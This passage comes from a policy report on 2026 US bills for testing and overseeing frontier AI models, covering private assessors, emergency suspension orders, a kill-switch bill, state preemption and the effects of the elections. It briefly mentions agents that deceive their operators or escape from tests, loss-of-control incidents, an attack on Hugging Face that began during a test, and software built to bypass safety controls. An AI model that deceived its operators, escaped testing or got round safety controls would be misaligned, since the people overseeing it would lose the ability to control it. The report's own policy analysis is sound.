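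- "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and have an independent auditor check every year that they do.
- "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must also retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" that can look at unredacted records at any time.

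About five companies are in the top group, according to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The spending test closes a gap in the June draft, which counted only revenue and so would have missed a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

The private assessor would judge whether a company keeps catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk, given how likely and how large each is. That standard could be easy to meet. If an assessor expected a model to bring $50 billion in benefits, a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster would offset only $10 million of them. The standard would matter mainly if assessors took much larger disasters seriously, and they would have little data on those.

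The company would choose its assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would address this by licensing assessors. An assessor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. The White House accord has nothing comparable for the auditors its signatories are hiring.

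If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company, first for up to 45 days and then for up to 90 days at a time. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had no such procedure when the government restricted Claude Fable 5.

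Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through these emergency orders. That limit might not have protected Anthropic in June, because officials could have cited other national-security grounds.

Of the bills in the table, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering the incidents of 2026. Developers would have to report a loss of control whether or not the model was for sale, and large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But Commerce could only raise the bill's computing-power threshold of 10^26. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover those models until Congress changed the law.

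The July bill would do little for government testing itself. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the June draft would have given CAISI a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current appropriation. The summary of the July bill includes neither provision. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have oversight, and private organisations would do the assessments.

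If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August to write the main rules, and companies would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors.

### Government testers or private ones?

Gottheimer thinks private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. In October, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who could chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, published a framework under which NIST would set standards and both the government and private groups would test models continuously.

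An aide to the committee's Democrats told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon might need national-security expertise, while outside groups might be good at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). This fits what happened in 2026, when METR investigated the Hugging Face agents and the security agencies worked mainly on cyber.

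Cantwell's position has changed a lot in a year. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Her October framework has no legal text yet, and its penalties are undecided.

Two other proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of one on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already used the name in July for a plan to have NIST lead the testing and verification of models. His plan would also ban software made to bypass safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring. Of all these proposals,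 Warner's plan is closest to the existing system, because CAISI is already part of NIST.

### A shutdown power without tests

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

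The bill probably would not have covered the attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to others and counts only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began during a test, and the main model involved had not been released. The bill also applies only if the operator earned $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new model might escape the rules in its first year unless regulators treated it as the same system as its predecessor.

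### Did the security argument win over Republicans?

Each of the four bills in the table has a Republican among its lead sponsors, but none appears to have had a floor vote, so the evidence is limited to a few sponsors.

Gottheimer's case is the one most focused on security. He said his bill would let the country "win the race the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He announced it together with a ban on Chinese AI models on government devices. China hawks ought to find this argument the most appealing, but Lawler was the only Republican to introduce the bill with him.

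The leading hawks have mostly backed security measures that don't require testing. In June 2025 Gottheimer introduced a bill with John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, and the committee's senior Democrat. The bill would have the NSA write a "playbook" for protecting American AI from foreign adversaries (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025).

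In July 2026, Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the push for chip controls, joined Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, on another voluntary measure. It would let AI companies agree with one another to delay or limit the release of dangerous models, working through bodies such as CAISI or the NSA's AI Security Center. Competition law might otherwise treat such an agreement as collusion. According to Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), companies would have to give written notice first.

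The FRONTIER Act has done better with Republicans, who make up three of its six original sponsors. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The Republican sponsors' arguments are only partly about security. Obernolte promised "clear rules of the road" and American leadership as well as protection from catastrophe, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the bill targets only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill also included a limit on state regulation, which many Republicans want.

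Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, used competition with China to argue for both halves of that bargain. In June she warned against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws. In July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, she said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that innovation and guardrails were "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

Hawley, who has gone furthest of the Republicans, relies least on security arguments. His statement on the testing bill cited civil liberties and workers as well as national security. A month before the kill switch bill, Moran proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities and incidents within seven days, appealing to the rule of law and human oversight, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

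Security concerns have therefore helped Democrats find individual Republican partners, but they haven't persuaded the hawks as a group to support mandatory testing. The break-ins may matter more in the long run. Ted Cruz, who in 2024 objected to any new AI bureaucracy, recently said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. He is also working on a Senate bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

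### State laws and the fight over preemption

The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois address the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe, whether or not a foreign adversary is responsible. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires outside audits.

The technology industry and the White House want federal law to replace such rules, which lawyers call preemption. Their first attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Since December 2025 the administration has tried to get a similar result without Congress:

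- **11 December 2025.** Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created the Justice Department's taskforce for challenging state AI laws. It also threatened states that have "onerous" laws with the loss of some federal broadband money.
- **12 February 2026.** The White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.
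- **20 March 2026.** The White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **1 July 2026.** The Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override state laws such as Colorado's to the extent that they conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. But Colorado rewrote its law in May before any court had ruled on the question, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). So the threat of a lawsuit can weaken a state law even if the legal theory behind the suit is doubtful. In Utah, Fiefia won a Republican primary in June despite the White House's opposition to his AI bill. He beat a sitting senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast's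 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports, though other issues may have decided the race.

Congress can override state law, but the FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to agree on the terms. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against it, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The narrower July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors aimed this clause at the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

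On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a revised summary that would make the federal rules a minimum, letting states keep laws with stronger protections. She would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, Lau and colleagues report. By late November, Trahan had not released the full text and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

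Under a federal minimum standard, courts would have to decide which law was more protective when state and federal rules differed in kind. A state might, for example, require audits twice as often as the federal law but let companies use auditors who are less independent. Industry objects to a minimum standard because every state could still add its own rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, told a panel on 1 December that companies need "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

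### What the elections changed

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 House seats, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Much of that concern was about data centres, and voters passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting them, so the election was not necessarily a mandate for testing models.

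The new majorities make it much easier to bring a testing bill to a vote, but not to make it law over Trump's objection. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, sets out the vote thresholds in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The table shows how many Republicans would have to join if every Democrat voted for a bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
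|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |

Winning over four Republican senators seems achievable. Wiblin names Hawley and John Kennedy of Louisiana among the Republicans who have pushed for action on AI. Winning over eleven would be much harder, and Wiblin thinks a bill that could attract that many might be too weak to be very useful.

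Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", but the White House has asked Congress for a single national standard. A law that required testing and preempted state AI laws would give each side something it wants. The FRONTIER Act offered that trade in July, with private assessments as the required testing. Trahan's revision removes much of what the White House would gain, which probably improves the bill's chances among House Democrats and makes a veto more likely.

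The old Congress sits until 3 January, with Republicans still in control of the House. Lieu wants it to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in these last weeks, known as the lame-duck session. The easiest way would be to add it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, but the AI measures that leaders had agreed to include by early December were about chips and chipmaking equipment. If a bill reaches the president in roughly the last ten days of a Congress, he can also block it by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him.

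Any bill not enacted by 3 January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be better placed to do so, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, with federal rules as a minimum.

The Democrats will first have to agree among themselves. Between them, the bills would give the leading role to four different departments, so several committees would be involved. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go much further than testing and ban "superintelligence". Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants to require AI companies to obtain a federal charter and to prove in government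 testing facilities that high-risk systems are safe before releasing them.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October, which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an outline that includes independent safety testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Support from a leading developer makes it harder to argue that compulsory tests would cripple the industry, though such rules could burden Anthropic's smaller rivals more than Anthropic itself.

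The new majorities can investigate without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena companies for records of safety incidents and ask the Commerce Department for the evaluations that CAISI has stopped publishing. Companies have fewer grounds for refusing than the administration, which could cite classification or executive privilege. A court fight with the administration might outlast the session.
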